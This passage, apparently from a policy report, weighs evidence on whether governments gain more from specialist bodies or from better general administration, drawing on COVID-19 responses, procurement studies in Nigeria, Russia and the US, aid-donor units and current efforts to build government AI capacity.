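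Trust was much more strongly linked to infection rates. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had 12.9 per cent fewer infections (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8 per cent). For trust in other people, the estimate was 40.3 per cent (24.3 to 51.4 per cent). These figures assume that trust caused the difference, which the study was not designed to show. A causal effect is plausible, since people who trust the authorities and each other may be more willing to follow advice and get vaccinated. Among richer countries, those with more trust vaccinated more of their people.

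The study is weaker evidence against the value of general competence than it first appears. Countries with less corrupt governments had significantly fewer infections, and honest administration is part of running a government well. Rich countries tend to have more effective governments, so adjusting for income probably removed some of the effect of good government. The infection estimates were also rough for countries with poor records, which could make a real link between effective government and fewer infections hard to detect. The estimates for Afghanistan, for example, imply 988 infections per 1,000 people.

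### Why other researchers found a link

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues replied in BMJ Global Health in 2023. They compared each country's excess deaths with the number it would have had if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country. After allowing for income, they found that countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality. The link was strongest for the risk environment category, which is closer to general competence than to skill in controlling disease.

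Many earlier studies had found the reverse, because they used official death counts. A country with good laboratories finds more of its cases and so looks worse. In a later paper, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) showed that better-prepared countries had recorded their infections and deaths more completely. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* also singled out the detection score as a possible explanation for deaths missing from the official figures.

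However, Bollyky and colleagues also corrected for unreported deaths and age, so these corrections can't by themselves explain the disagreement. A more likely explanation is that Bollyky and colleagues split deaths into infections and the chance of dying from one, and tested each against a strict threshold. If preparedness slightly reduced both, each effect might have been too small to pass. Ledesma and colleagues combined the two and made fewer adjustments, which left more variation for preparedness to explain.

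Results also depend on the dates a study covers. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and Britain, those with higher scores tended to have more deaths per head early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.) By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so better-prepared countries then tended to have fewer deaths. Preparedness may have been more useful for delivering vaccines than for stopping the first wave. The first wave also struck some well-connected rich countries before others had any warning.

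The reply also has a serious weakness. Ledesma and colleagues found the link with one set of excess-death estimates, but not with those of the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths. Where a country keeps poor death records, all such estimates depend on a model that fills the gaps using other information about the country, and the model can create or hide a correlation.

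The effects of wealth are also hard to separate from those of good government. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that correcting for age hardly changed the ranking of the countries studied, but that richer countries had clearly lower excess mortality. Richer countries can better afford hospitals, and their people can better afford to stay at home, but these countries also tend to have more capable states.

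Bollyky and colleagues' results imply that the capacity experts could score in 2019 hardly transferred to the pandemic, while Ledesma and colleagues' results imply that it saved lives, although the United States and Britain still did badly. Ledesma and colleagues' view seems somewhat more plausible for deaths over the whole pandemic, but the evidence is too fragile to estimate how much an extra point on the preparedness index is worth. The index also combines laboratories, hospitals and political stability in one score, so a funder can't use either result to choose between a disease agency and a better civil service.

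### Two disease agencies and one test

South Korea had rebuilt its disease agency after a failed response to Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus related to the one behind COVID-19. A traveller brought MERS home in 2015, and it infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The disease spread in hospitals, which the government at first refused to name.

Afterwards the government gave the agency's head the rank of vice-minister, hired more outbreak investigators and opened a permanent emergency centre. New laws let investigators trace contacts through phone and bank card records, which considerably reduced privacy, and let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 the agency's experts practised responding to a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia.

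On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases, the agency met about 20 companies and asked them to develop tests. Regulators approved the first test on 4 February. South Korea recorded fewer than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, while Britain, with about 30 per cent more people, recorded more than 70,000.

This is good evidence that specialist competence can transfer between related crises, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts. But the agency also relied on South Korea's biotechnology companies, national health insurance and a public that readily wore masks. And MERS had given politicians a recent reason to pay for preparations, which is hard to reproduce with a grant.

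American regulators also authorised their country's first test on 4 February. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had designed it and made the kits in its own laboratory. Within days, state laboratories reported that one of the test's three components was giving unreliable results. The CDC later found contamination and a design fault. National Public Radio reported that the agency had sent out the kits even though a final quality check suggested about a third of them could fail.

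Finding a way round the fault took most of February. Other laboratories could have made tests, but the declaration of a public health emergency meant they first needed federal authorisation, and the regulator did not relax this rule until 29 February. By early March South Korea had tested more than 100,000 people and the United States a few thousand at most.

The CDC had more than 10,000 staff and a worldwide reputation, and the United States had the top score for detection. The CDC's failure shows the danger of relying on one specialist body for something everybody needs. South Korea's agency set the requirements and checked the results but left production to several companies, so one bad batch could not have stopped testing nationwide.

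### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

In spring 2020, Britain created the Vaccine Taskforce and, within weeks, NHS Test and Trace. The taskforce is among the most admired parts of the country's pandemic response, while Test and Trace is among the most criticised. They had the same prime minister and the same civil service, and both had leaders from outside the civil service.

| | Vaccine Taskforce | NHS Test and Trace |
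|---|---|---|
| Started | April 2020 | May 2020 |
| Leader | Kate Bingham, an investor in drug companies | Dido Harding, a former telecoms chief executive |
| Main task | Find and buy vaccines, and expand manufacturing | Test the public, trace contacts and persuade them to isolate |
| Money | £2.9 billion for its first five vaccine contracts | £37 billion budgeted over two years |
| End | Closed in September 2022 | Merged into a new health agency in October 2021 |

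In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham described the taskforce's first team as a few civil servants who knew little about the drug industry and had no close relationships with vaccine companies. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, set up an outside advisory board to fill the gap. The government then appointed Bingham as chair in May. She worked within the business department but with the chair "reporting directly to the Prime Minister". Her deputy, Clive Dix, also came from the industry. He told the inquiry that Britain had previously lacked a structure for working across industry, universities and government.

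That expertise shaped what the taskforce bought. In a presentation, the UK Vaccine Taskforce put the chance of success for a vaccine in clinical trials at under 15 per cent, so it chose several vaccines that worked in different ways. If seven vaccines each had an independent 15 per cent chance, the chance of at least one working would be about 68 per cent. A purchasing office that judged each contract separately would have had trouble justifying any of them. The taskforce could move quickly because a small panel of ministers and officials approved its contracts, without the usual round of approvals from different departments.

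By December 2020 the taskforce had signed five contracts for up to 267 million doses, according to the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament. Britain began vaccinating that month, before any other European country. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett cites an estimate that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023.

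The taskforce deserves credit for only some of those lives, because Britain would have obtained vaccines eventually, as its neighbours did. The taskforce mainly got them sooner. By the end of March 2021 nearly half of Britain's people had received a first dose, compared with about one in eight in the EU, although the gap was partly because Britain delayed second doses to give more people a first.

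The taskforce also depended on institutions that already existed. The medicines regulator examined trial data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application, and authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020. Oxford University's researchers adapted a method they had already used in their work on a MERS vaccine. Their institute had once struggled to get government support after its initial funding from a drug company ended, according to a UK Vaccine Taskforce review (2020). The health service had records of almost everyone's age and medical history, and already gave millions of flu vaccinations every winter. As prime minister, Starmer (2026) gave this universal service part of the credit in a statement to Parliament.

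The health service also helped produce a major success without the taskforce. Oxford researchers used its hospitals for the RECOVERY trial, which compared COVID-19 treatments and showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. By March 2021 the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide. A new team might have designed the same trial but could not have built a national network of hospitals in a few weeks.

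Not every taskforce did as well. A group representing clinically vulnerable families told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that some of the drugs the Antivirals Taskforce obtained were unsuitable for many of the people who most needed them. Paxlovid, for example, cannot be taken with some medicines that people with weak immune systems commonly use. The group was speaking for its members, but its example suggests that creating a taskforce does not guarantee that the government will buy the right things.

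### Test and Trace

Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but not enough coordinated laboratories to use it widely, according to a summary of the Inquiry's latest findings in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Widespread community testing stopped in March. Public Health England, the specialist agency responsible for outbreaks, was far too small. In February the government's scientific advisers recorded that the agency could trace the contacts of about five new cases a week, or perhaps 50 if it expanded.

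The government therefore built a new national service around private laboratories and call centres. A lawyer for the Inquiry said Harding had spent "a career in telecoms" from 2010, and she also chaired a body that oversaw hospitals. She knew how to run a large consumer business but was not a public health specialist. By February 2021 the service employed about 2,500 consultants at an average of about £1,100 a day. The service was new and well funded, but it is only a partial example of a specialist body because most of its staff lacked long experience of tracing disease.

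Test and Trace built testing capacity fast, from about 100,000 tests a day to several hundred thousand by the end of 2020, but it was worse at using that capacity. The NAO found that in mid-June 2020, the call handlers were busy for 1 per cent of their paid time. In October, when cases were rising, only 14 per cent of people tested in person got a result within 24 hours. The service was reaching about two-thirds of the contacts it knew of, below the 80 per cent that scientific advisers had recommended.

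The Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded in October 2021 that Test and Trace had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of transmission. The programme had a two-year budget of £37 billion, which is often misquoted as the amount it spent. In the first year it spent £13.5 billion and left £8.7 billion of that year's budget unused, so a lack of money was not what held it back.

An accident in autumn 2020 provides better evidence about tracing itself. Public Health England transferred test results using an old spreadsheet format with too few rows. Nearly 16,000 cases went missing for up to a week, and nobody traced their contacts in that time. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas that lost many cases with similar areas that lost few. They estimated that prompt tracing reduced the infections that followed a case by 63 per cent, so the committee may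 have been too harsh on tracing as a method. The accident also shows how badly a routine data management failure can damage a programme costing billions.

Isolation, the last step, depended least on medical expertise. People who cannot afford to lose a week's wages may ignore even a prompt phone call telling them to isolate, and the Inquiry found that financial and practical support was insufficient. Its report, published on 19 November (Cabinet Office, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026), calls for a single UK-wide system with reliable payments for people who isolate.

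Local public health directors welcomed the plan but wanted a clear role in it from the start. De Souza, writing for their association, also asked for routine access to health data down to postcode level, because local teams had lacked timely figures during the pandemic. Their requests support spending on general capacity, since the same data would help with ordinary health problems. The directors represent local teams, so they favour giving them more resources, but the national service did start with little local knowledge.

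The difference in expertise between the two leaders probably mattered, but less than the difference between their tasks. A small team could choose and buy vaccines by making a few dozen important decisions, and the health service knew how to deliver them. Test and Trace had to change the behaviour of millions of people every week, which required help from employers, councils and the benefits system. Even a brilliant director could not have made all of them work well by summer.

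### Buying in a hurry

General administration had its own failures. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026), health and care staff went without adequate protective equipment, and flawed systems and poor planning also delayed the purchase of ventilators and testing equipment. Officials gave priority to suppliers recommended by politicians and other senior figures through a "VIP lane" that Hallett, the inquiry's chair, called misguided.

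The Inquiry's main remedy for this was a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement, rather than a new expert body or better purchasing everywhere, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026). These officials could do ordinary work most of the time and buy masks, computer equipment or generators in a crisis. This would be a cheap way to help general capacity carry over to a new crisis, provided the government keeps up the training during quiet years.

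### Keeping what worked

Governments are bad at keeping such capacity. The UK's Vaccine Taskforce ended in September 2022, less than two and a half years after it began, according to the government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. In a December 2020 report, the taskforce had urged the government to build a permanent system for developing and making vaccines. The report became public only in 2024, when Dix gave it to a parliamentary committee, according to Wise (2024). By then the government had sold an unfinished national vaccine manufacturing centre to a private company. In April 2026 Hallett recommended a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts and warned that Britain must not allow its vaccine capability "to wither".

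South Korea made its disease agency more independent in September 2020. Britain replaced Public Health England with a new agency a year later, but people inside and outside government disagreed about whether the old one deserved the blame. Both reorganisations came when attention to the pandemic was high, and neither country has since faced a test as severe.

The Vaccine Taskforce did have one lasting influence on AI policy. When the British government announced the team that became AISI, it named the Vaccine Taskforce as the model. The new team also had a chair from outside government who reported directly to the prime minister, but it had no equivalent of the health service, which had given people the vaccines.

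## What better general management is known to improve

National scores like those in the COVID-19 comparisons are too broad to show which management improvements help, so some economists have compared offices within one country that do similar work. The best of these studies cover small public works in Nigeria and government purchasing in Russia and the United States. They are good evidence that general competence makes a measurable difference, although none concerns a crisis.

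### Finishing projects in Nigeria

Nigerian ministries and agencies manage thousands of small public works, such as wells and roads. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Rasul and Rogger used independent engineers' assessments of how much of the work contractors had completed on each of 4,700 projects. They also surveyed the 63 responsible organisations about how they managed staff, using a method economists had developed for private firms.

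The survey measured autonomy, meaning how much say officials had in planning and carrying out their work, and how much managers monitored officials and rewarded or punished them for results. Completion rates were 18 per cent higher in organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy, and 14 per cent lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring. (An average office that rose by one standard deviation would typically overtake about a third of the others.)

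Because the engineers were independent, a bad manager could not inflate the results. Several organisations also built the same kinds of project, so Rasul and Rogger could compare one organisation's wells with another's. But nobody assigned management styles at random. Managers may tighten monitoring because projects are already failing, and officials who finish their projects may earn more freedom. The study therefore shows a correlation that is consistent with the case for autonomy but does not prove it.

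Even so, it should worry anyone planning a reform that consists mostly of new targets and reports. If an official's work is too varied for a few indicators to capture, close monitoring may reward the official for filling in forms rather than for completing projects such as wells.

### Paying less in Russia

Russian schools, hospitals and ministries buy their own supplies but follow the same federal law. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied 16 million purchases these bodies made through electronic auctions between 2011 and 2016. To compare similar goods, they trained software on customs records to sort the purchases into narrow categories. They repeated the analysis on medicines alone, since a given drug is the same whoever buys it, and got very similar results.

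A high price might be the fault of the purchasing official or of the organisation, for example if it demands awkward delivery dates. Best and colleagues could tell these apart because officials often changed employers or worked for several at once. The average official worked with about five organisations. In roughly 65,000 cases, an organisation switched from one official to another, so the researchers could see what happened to its prices.

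When an organisation replaced an official from the worst quarter with one from the best, the prices it paid fell by 18 per cent on average. Prices had not been falling beforehand, and they rose by a similar amount when an organisation replaced an official from the best quarter with one from the worst, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

Officials and their organisations together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in prices, in roughly equal shares. A 2017 draft put the total at 60 per cent, so the exact figure depends on the data and the statistical method. Buyers who paid less set lower maximum prices, attracted more bidders and tended to have fewer problems afterwards, such as delays and renegotiated contracts. Measures of corruption did not predict which buyers would do well.

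Best and colleagues estimate that raising the worst quarter of buyers to the level of the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12 per cent, or $10 billion a year. The estimate is based on the gap between good and bad buyers, not on the results of a programme that closed it, so a funder would still need to know how to improve the bad ones.

Changing the rules may be easier than changing the officials who apply them. For part of each year, Russia paid suppliers of certain foreign goods only 85 per cent of their winning bid if a domestic supplier had competed. This rule cut prices by 12 per cent when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, because it drew more local firms into auctions that had attracted few bidders. The most effective quarter saved only 0.7 per cent, and some of the best officials paid more. A reform that imposes one rule on every department could likewise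 help weak departments but hamper strong ones.

The evidence from Russia also raises the concern that a more capable state can do more harm. If the Russian government saved $10 billion a year on supplies, it could spend the money on hospitals or on the invasion of Ukraine that it began in 2022. Specialist bodies carry a similar risk, since a team that knows which model is best at hacking can help its own government attack others. Even a funder who supports only protective functions, such as hospital security, cannot control how the state spends the money it saves.

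### Key employees and contracts in the United States

The Russian study left out services and construction because no two contracts are quite alike. A government that needs a secure data centre or help after a cyberattack will be buying construction or services. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, filled part of this gap by studying 122,533 US federal contracts for services and works from 2010 to 2015.

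One study measured the competence of 96 federal bureaus with a survey that asked employees to rate the overall quality of their unit's work. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings, but in a simple comparison their contracts ran later and further over budget than those of the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs, which had the lowest. This is probably because the more competent bureaus buy more difficult things.

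To get round this, Decarolis and colleagues used the deaths of employees, which would change a bureau's competence by chance. They counted deaths among managers and other white-collar staff under 50 on at least middling pay, whose loss would probably disrupt an office most. They also counted deaths among white-collar staff in the state where a contractor was working. Bureaus that suffered such deaths had lower ratings and worse contracts.

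If the deaths affected contracts only by lowering competence, a bureau one standard deviation more competent would have 23 per cent fewer days of delay and 29 per cent lower cost overruns. It would also renegotiate its contracts about half as often. Raising every bureau to the level of a NASA research centre at the 90th percentile would save $2.6 billion a year in overruns.

The result depends heavily on that "if". A sudden death leaves work undone, so the estimates may partly measure the disruption of losing a key person, however well the office was run. Large bureaus are also more likely to lose somebody in a given year, and they may differ from small ones in other ways. When the researchers compared each bureau with itself over time, they found no significant effect, though the ratings changed so little from year to year that an effect would have been hard to detect this way. The study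 is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Competence mattered more in bureaus with complex contracts, which suggests it may also matter in emergencies. Cooperation seemed to matter more than individual skill. Employees' answers about whether colleagues worked well together accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in competence ratings, compared with 40 per cent for answers about recruiting skilled people. The same employees answered all these questions, so general contentment in an office could have raised all its scores. Still, the result supports Decarolis and colleagues' doubt that certificates for individual purchasing officers are enough. Reformers might achieve more by improving how lawyers, engineers and buyers work together.

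### Which of these skills an AI emergency needs

All these studies deal with work that offices do repeatedly and that outsiders can measure, such as whether projects get finished and how high prices are. Researchers need thousands of similar cases to separate good management from luck, so no comparable study of AI emergencies could exist yet. How far the findings apply to work on AI depends on the task.

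| Task in an AI emergency | Closest evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buying computing power | Better-run US bureaus have fewer delays and overruns | An emergency leaves little time to attract bidders |
| Patching systems | Nigerian officials with more autonomy finish more projects | Repairs take hours or days, and public works take months |
| Hiring quickly | The US Tech Force, described below | It recruits mostly junior engineers |
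| Coordinating departments | Cooperation goes with competence inside US bureaus | The study did not measure cooperation between departments |
| Judging whether a model is dangerous | None | Mistakes may stay hidden until the model does harm |

Buying computing power looks most like the tasks in the purchasing studies, but the skills that saved money in Russia might save less on computing power. Russian buyers paid less by attracting more bidders, but only a few companies can supply advanced chips or large cloud contracts at short notice. The American results are more relevant because a late or badly written contract can do more harm in an emergency than a high price.

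Autonomy should help with the kind of repairs many organisations needed after Mythos exposed flaws in their software. A manager who can take a website offline without asking several committees will fix it sooner. But somebody also has to check which systems remain unpatched. The Nigerian finding on monitoring is a poor guide here, because counting unpatched servers is much simpler than judging an official's whole performance.

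General management helps least with evaluating AI models. A Russian purchasing officer learns the price as soon as the auction ends, whereas a tester who wrongly clears a model may not discover the mistake for months. Good managers can give testers time, equipment and freedom to report bad news, but they can't replace the testers' expertise.

General reform also spreads money thinly over work unrelated to AI. If a donor divided $50 million equally among the 96 bureaus in the American study, each would get about $520,000, slightly less than the initial value of one average contract. Most of the improvement would be in ordinary building work and services.

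A treasury can answer this objection better than a donor can. Any reduction in overruns is worth having even if no AI emergency ever happens, and $2.6 billion a year would pay for a fully equipped American AI testing centre about 30 times over. A donor whose purpose is AI safety cannot count cheaper roads as a success, so it makes more sense for that donor to improve a few functions that an AI emergency would need, such as cyber defence, technical hiring and emergency purchasing.

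### Better tools in the same offices

The savings might not reach AI work anyway. Lewis, writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, points out that federal budget rules often stop agencies from keeping what they save, and that spending deadlines encourage them to spend their whole budget. For example, when the price of cloud computing fell, government costs rarely fell with it.

Lewis argues more broadly that new tools achieve little in an agency that keeps its old procedures, and she calls the result "faster inefficiency". Her example is the paper files of retired federal employees, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, stores underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. OPM could use AI to read scanned files instantly, but somebody would still have to fetch and handle each paper record. If reading took a tenth of the total time,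 AI could save at most that tenth.

In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the 26-minute figure is out of date, but departments still have to do something useful with the time they save.

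Lewis recommends that agencies define the problem before buying anything, then give it to a small team that includes engineers, lawyers and the people who run the service. The team should test a solution on low-risk work and keep improving it. Agencies also need their own AI experts, because most federal IT work goes to contractors, who will otherwise define the problem in ways that suit their products. So even this proposal for general reform includes some specialists, who would work throughout government instead of in one institute.

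She is less persuasive on the pace of AI. In January 2026 she described the more dramatic risks as hypothetical and expected AI's effects on government to be gradual. Three months later, Mythos was finding software flaws faster than organisations could repair them. That weakens her forecast but supports her main point, because the work that people and offices had to do was still the slow part.

### Engineers for every department

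The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is the largest current American attempt to spread technical skill through government. It places early-career engineers in federal agencies for two years, and OPM aimed to recruit 1,000 people for the first group. OPM handles applications centrally so that agencies don't have to run their own searches.

OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April 2026. By May it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the programme was "going really well", although after almost a year it had reached half its goal of 1,000. If recruitment continued at the pace of the previous five months, the Tech Force would reach that goal in spring 2027. OPM would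 then need to replace about 500 people a year to keep it at that size.

This is still a good result on absorptive capacity. In five months the Tech Force added about three times as many engineers as AISI and the American testing centre together probably employ as technical staff. The comparison makes the result look better than it is, because junior engineers are much easier to find than people who can test frontier models. The published figures also cover only recruitment, so it is too early to say whether agencies are using the recruits well.

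Central recruitment sped up only part of the process. The Department of Energy's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in June that agencies took a long time to bring in new recruits even after they had been selected. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote in a post in August that the legal preference for military veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He was temporarily put on administrative leave because of the post. Rules like this have strong supporters, which is one reason general hiring reform is harder than setting up a new team.

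OPM has also tried to change hiring more widely. In August it told agencies to put technical recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least 33 per cent of outside recruits be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). In November Kupor announced plans for Tech Force recruitment tracks for particular departments (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). Departments might then get people who suit their work, and Tech Force would become a little more like a set of specialist teams.

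The recruitment drive followed a year in which the same administration pushed federal employees out. Newhouse (2026) reports in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration had also used many of the drive's methods, such as job websites for students and shared advertisements for several agencies. Engineers on two-year terms can hardly replace the experience of the employees who left.

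### Britain's digital plans

Britain set broader targets in March 2025, when Starmer's government said that one in ten civil servants should work in a digital or technical role by 2030 and promised 2,000 technology apprentices. Counting roles is a weak test of skill, since a department can meet part of the target by relabelling existing jobs. In January 2026 the government published a roadmap that promised to transform how the state operates, according to Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (July 2026).

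MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) that the government had a vision of digital government but no detailed, measurable plan for achieving it. They said the government's roadmap had no overall measures of success. They also said the public sector needed more people with the right skills, including among its leaders, and depended heavily on a few large suppliers, such as Microsoft and Palantir.

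The committee was especially critical of the claim that digital government could save £45 billion a year. It thought such optimistic figures demoralised civil servants and taught them that the government would reward optimism over honest results. General reform is particularly vulnerable to inflated estimates because its benefits are spread so widely that almost any total can sound plausible. The committee also found that the government lacked good data on its digital spending, so ministers could not easily tell what they had got for the money.

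Old and insecure computer systems were common across the public sector, and the committee warned that the government was not meeting the data security standards needed to earn public trust. The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions came less than six months later. The committee's warning was about government generally, and there is no evidence yet that replacing old systems would have stopped that attack.

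One difficulty is deciding who should be in charge of fixing these problems. In July the National Audit Office asked for more central help for departments planning their future workforce, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), an opinion article published the same month, argued that putting AI policy in a different department from digital and data policy would make good decisions harder. An official who wants to use AI in a benefits office needs usable data, a secure computer system and advice on the model, and may now have to get them from different departments.

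## Outside money inside government: lessons from aid, and the options for AI funders

Foreign aid donors have been choosing for decades between funding specialist units and funding ordinary administration. A donor that wants to fight malaria in Uganda can add money to the health ministry's budget or pay for a separate team that works only on malaria. Philanthropists who want governments to handle AI better face a similar choice. They are also outsiders, and the people they want to fund are scarce.

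### Why aid donors like their own units

Aid officials call such a team a project implementation unit. It manages one donor's project, often alongside the ministry instead of within it. According to the OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011), some recipient governments said these units could spend money faster and manage risk better. A separate unit also lets a donor point to results its own money paid for.

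Donors often justify the units by saying they lack confidence in a government's own systems. However, the OECD found only a weak link between the quality of a country's financial systems and how much aid donors put through them. Moldova's and Kosovo's systems both scored well, but donors put 70 per cent of their aid to Moldova's government through its systems and only 20 per cent of their aid to Kosovo's government through its systems.

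The extra pay that attracts people to donor projects can draw them away from their ordinary work. Terry (2026), in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, summarises Maria Nagawa's research on officials in Uganda, where projects account for 78 per cent of aid to the public sector. An extra $10,000 a year in allowances, in a country where average income is little more than $1,000, made an official 28 percentage points more likely to choose a project. Officials who got the project they preferred worked harder on it and spent less time on their regular duties.

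Nearly half the officials said that aid projects increased inequality among colleagues. They also said they would put in more effort in departments with fairer pay and better coordination, so a project may reduce the effort of people who never join it. Having more say over a project made officials more likely to choose it but did not make them work harder. In Nigeria, however, organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects. Both results could be right, because Nagawa measured effort and the Nigerian study measured completed projects.

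AISI's technical allowance creates a similar pay gap between its staff and engineers elsewhere in the British government. But AISI hires many people from companies and universities who might never have taken an ordinary government job, so it probably takes fewer staff from other departments than an aid project does.

### The cost that each donor leaves to the others

Knack and Rahman's *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients* (2007) offers an explanation for why donors hire away officials even when this damages the government they want to help. If a donor hires a ministry's best accountant, its own project improves, but everything else the ministry does gets a little worse, including its work on other donors' projects. A donor that funds most of the projects in a country has reason to hold back because it bears most of this harm itself, while a donor with a small share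 leaves nearly all of it to others. Their mathematical model predicts that a donor will hire fewer officials if it has a larger share of the other projects or cares more about their success.

They tested this idea with an index of bureaucratic quality covering 1982 to 2001. Quality tended to decline where many donors each provided a small share of the aid. This is a correlation across countries, and donors may have crowded into countries whose administrations were already struggling.

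Later work found less harm. *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, by Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa, reports few negative effects on growth, school enrolment or bureaucratic quality, except where the recipient government lacked administrative capacity. That exception may apply to AI even in rich countries. The United States has plenty of accountants, but very few people can test a frontier model, and three donors each funding a new AI team would probably compete for the same people.

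In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors promised to cut the number of parallel units by two-thirds within five years. In the 32 countries that the OECD followed throughout, the number fell from 1,696 to 1,158, against a target of 565. This was a little less than half the promised reduction. Some governments had made units answer to the government instead of to donors, so part of the fall may reflect new reporting lines more than closures.

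The Paris Declaration did little to restrain donors because each still gained from having its own unit. In some recipient countries, including Ethiopia and Cambodia, local education groups directly asked donors to justify each new unit. Before paying for a new team, an AI funder could ask itself how it would justify the team and which offices the first ten recruits would leave.

### Strong units in weak states

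The best case for concentrating talent is *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), by the sociologist Erin McDonnell. It compares unusually effective offices in Ghana, including a policy analysis division in the finance ministry and the country's commercial courts, with ordinary offices in the same state. It also covers Nigeria, Kenya, Brazil and early twentieth-century China.

McDonnell argues that when capable officials are scarce, a government gets more from them by grouping them together than by spreading them out. One careful official in an office where nobody else keeps good records will soon give up or leave, but a dozen in the same office can check one another's work, train newcomers and make careful work seem normal. On this view, 28 good people should achieve more in a small government AI team than they would spread one each across 28 departments.

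Researchers call these offices *pockets of effectiveness*. Sam Hickey, who studies the politics of development, led a project on them in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia, and edited a 2023 book of the results. The project focused on finance ministries, central banks and tax authorities. Its researchers concluded that these offices did well mainly because rulers needed them and could protect them. Uganda's finance ministry was strong in the 1990s, when President Museveni needed it to stabilise the economy, but it lost influence as he spent more on staying in power. The American testing centre likewise lost much of its independence when its political sponsors disagreed about its purpose.

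Good practices sometimes spread from these pockets. China's Salt Inspectorate, which collected the salt tax, recruited staff by competitive examination and protected them from political dismissal. According to Julia Strauss's history of the period, the finance ministry used similar methods in other tax services around 1930. Copying the methods was fairly easy because the ministry controlled the other services, which did similar work, and could move experienced staff between them.

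A specialist team's practices are less likely to spread if they depend on a privilege that other offices don't have. Any department can use AISI's free testing software, but it would need permission and a larger budget to copy AISI's pay allowance. A funder that wants a specialist team to improve the rest of government should therefore pay for things that can spread to other departments, such as software, training and staff who later move there.

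### Paying for people

Private donors can't simply add researchers to the American government's payroll. Most federal agencies need permission from Congress to accept gifts, and a criminal law bars outsiders from adding to an official's salary for doing government work. Donors have therefore used several legal ways to provide support outside the ordinary budget.

Fellowships are the most established option. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Politico, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. A fellowship can begin within months and doesn't require the host to change its pay scales, but most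 fellows leave after a year or two, often just when they have learned how the office works.

An agency can also borrow an expert from a university or an approved non-profit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The home institution may keep paying the salary, and the loan can last up to two years, extendable to four. IFP suggests such loans for the American testing centre but considers them too piecemeal to staff even a small version of it.

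The EPIC Act would create a more permanent route by setting up a non-profit foundation to support NIST, including the testing centre. Companies and philanthropists could give the foundation money for fellowships and for joint projects with industry. Members have introduced the bill in two successive Congresses, but it has not passed. IFP, which supports the bill, accepts that Congress would still have to pay for the centre's core work. A foundation could bring in more people, but it couldn't keep the centre running if Congress stopped funding it.

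### Paying for research and computing

Governments and donors can also share the cost of research grants. AISI's Alignment Project pays for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. Its budget grew from £15 million to £27 million, according to Granted AI, a website about research funding. The first round attracted more than 800 applications and supported 60 projects in eight countries, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

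AISI turned down about 12 of every 13 grant applicants, which suggests that outside researchers could use more money than AISI could spend on its own staff. How much more depends on how many of the rejected proposals were good. But grants do less for government than staff do, because a professor with a grant has no duty to help a minister during an emergency.

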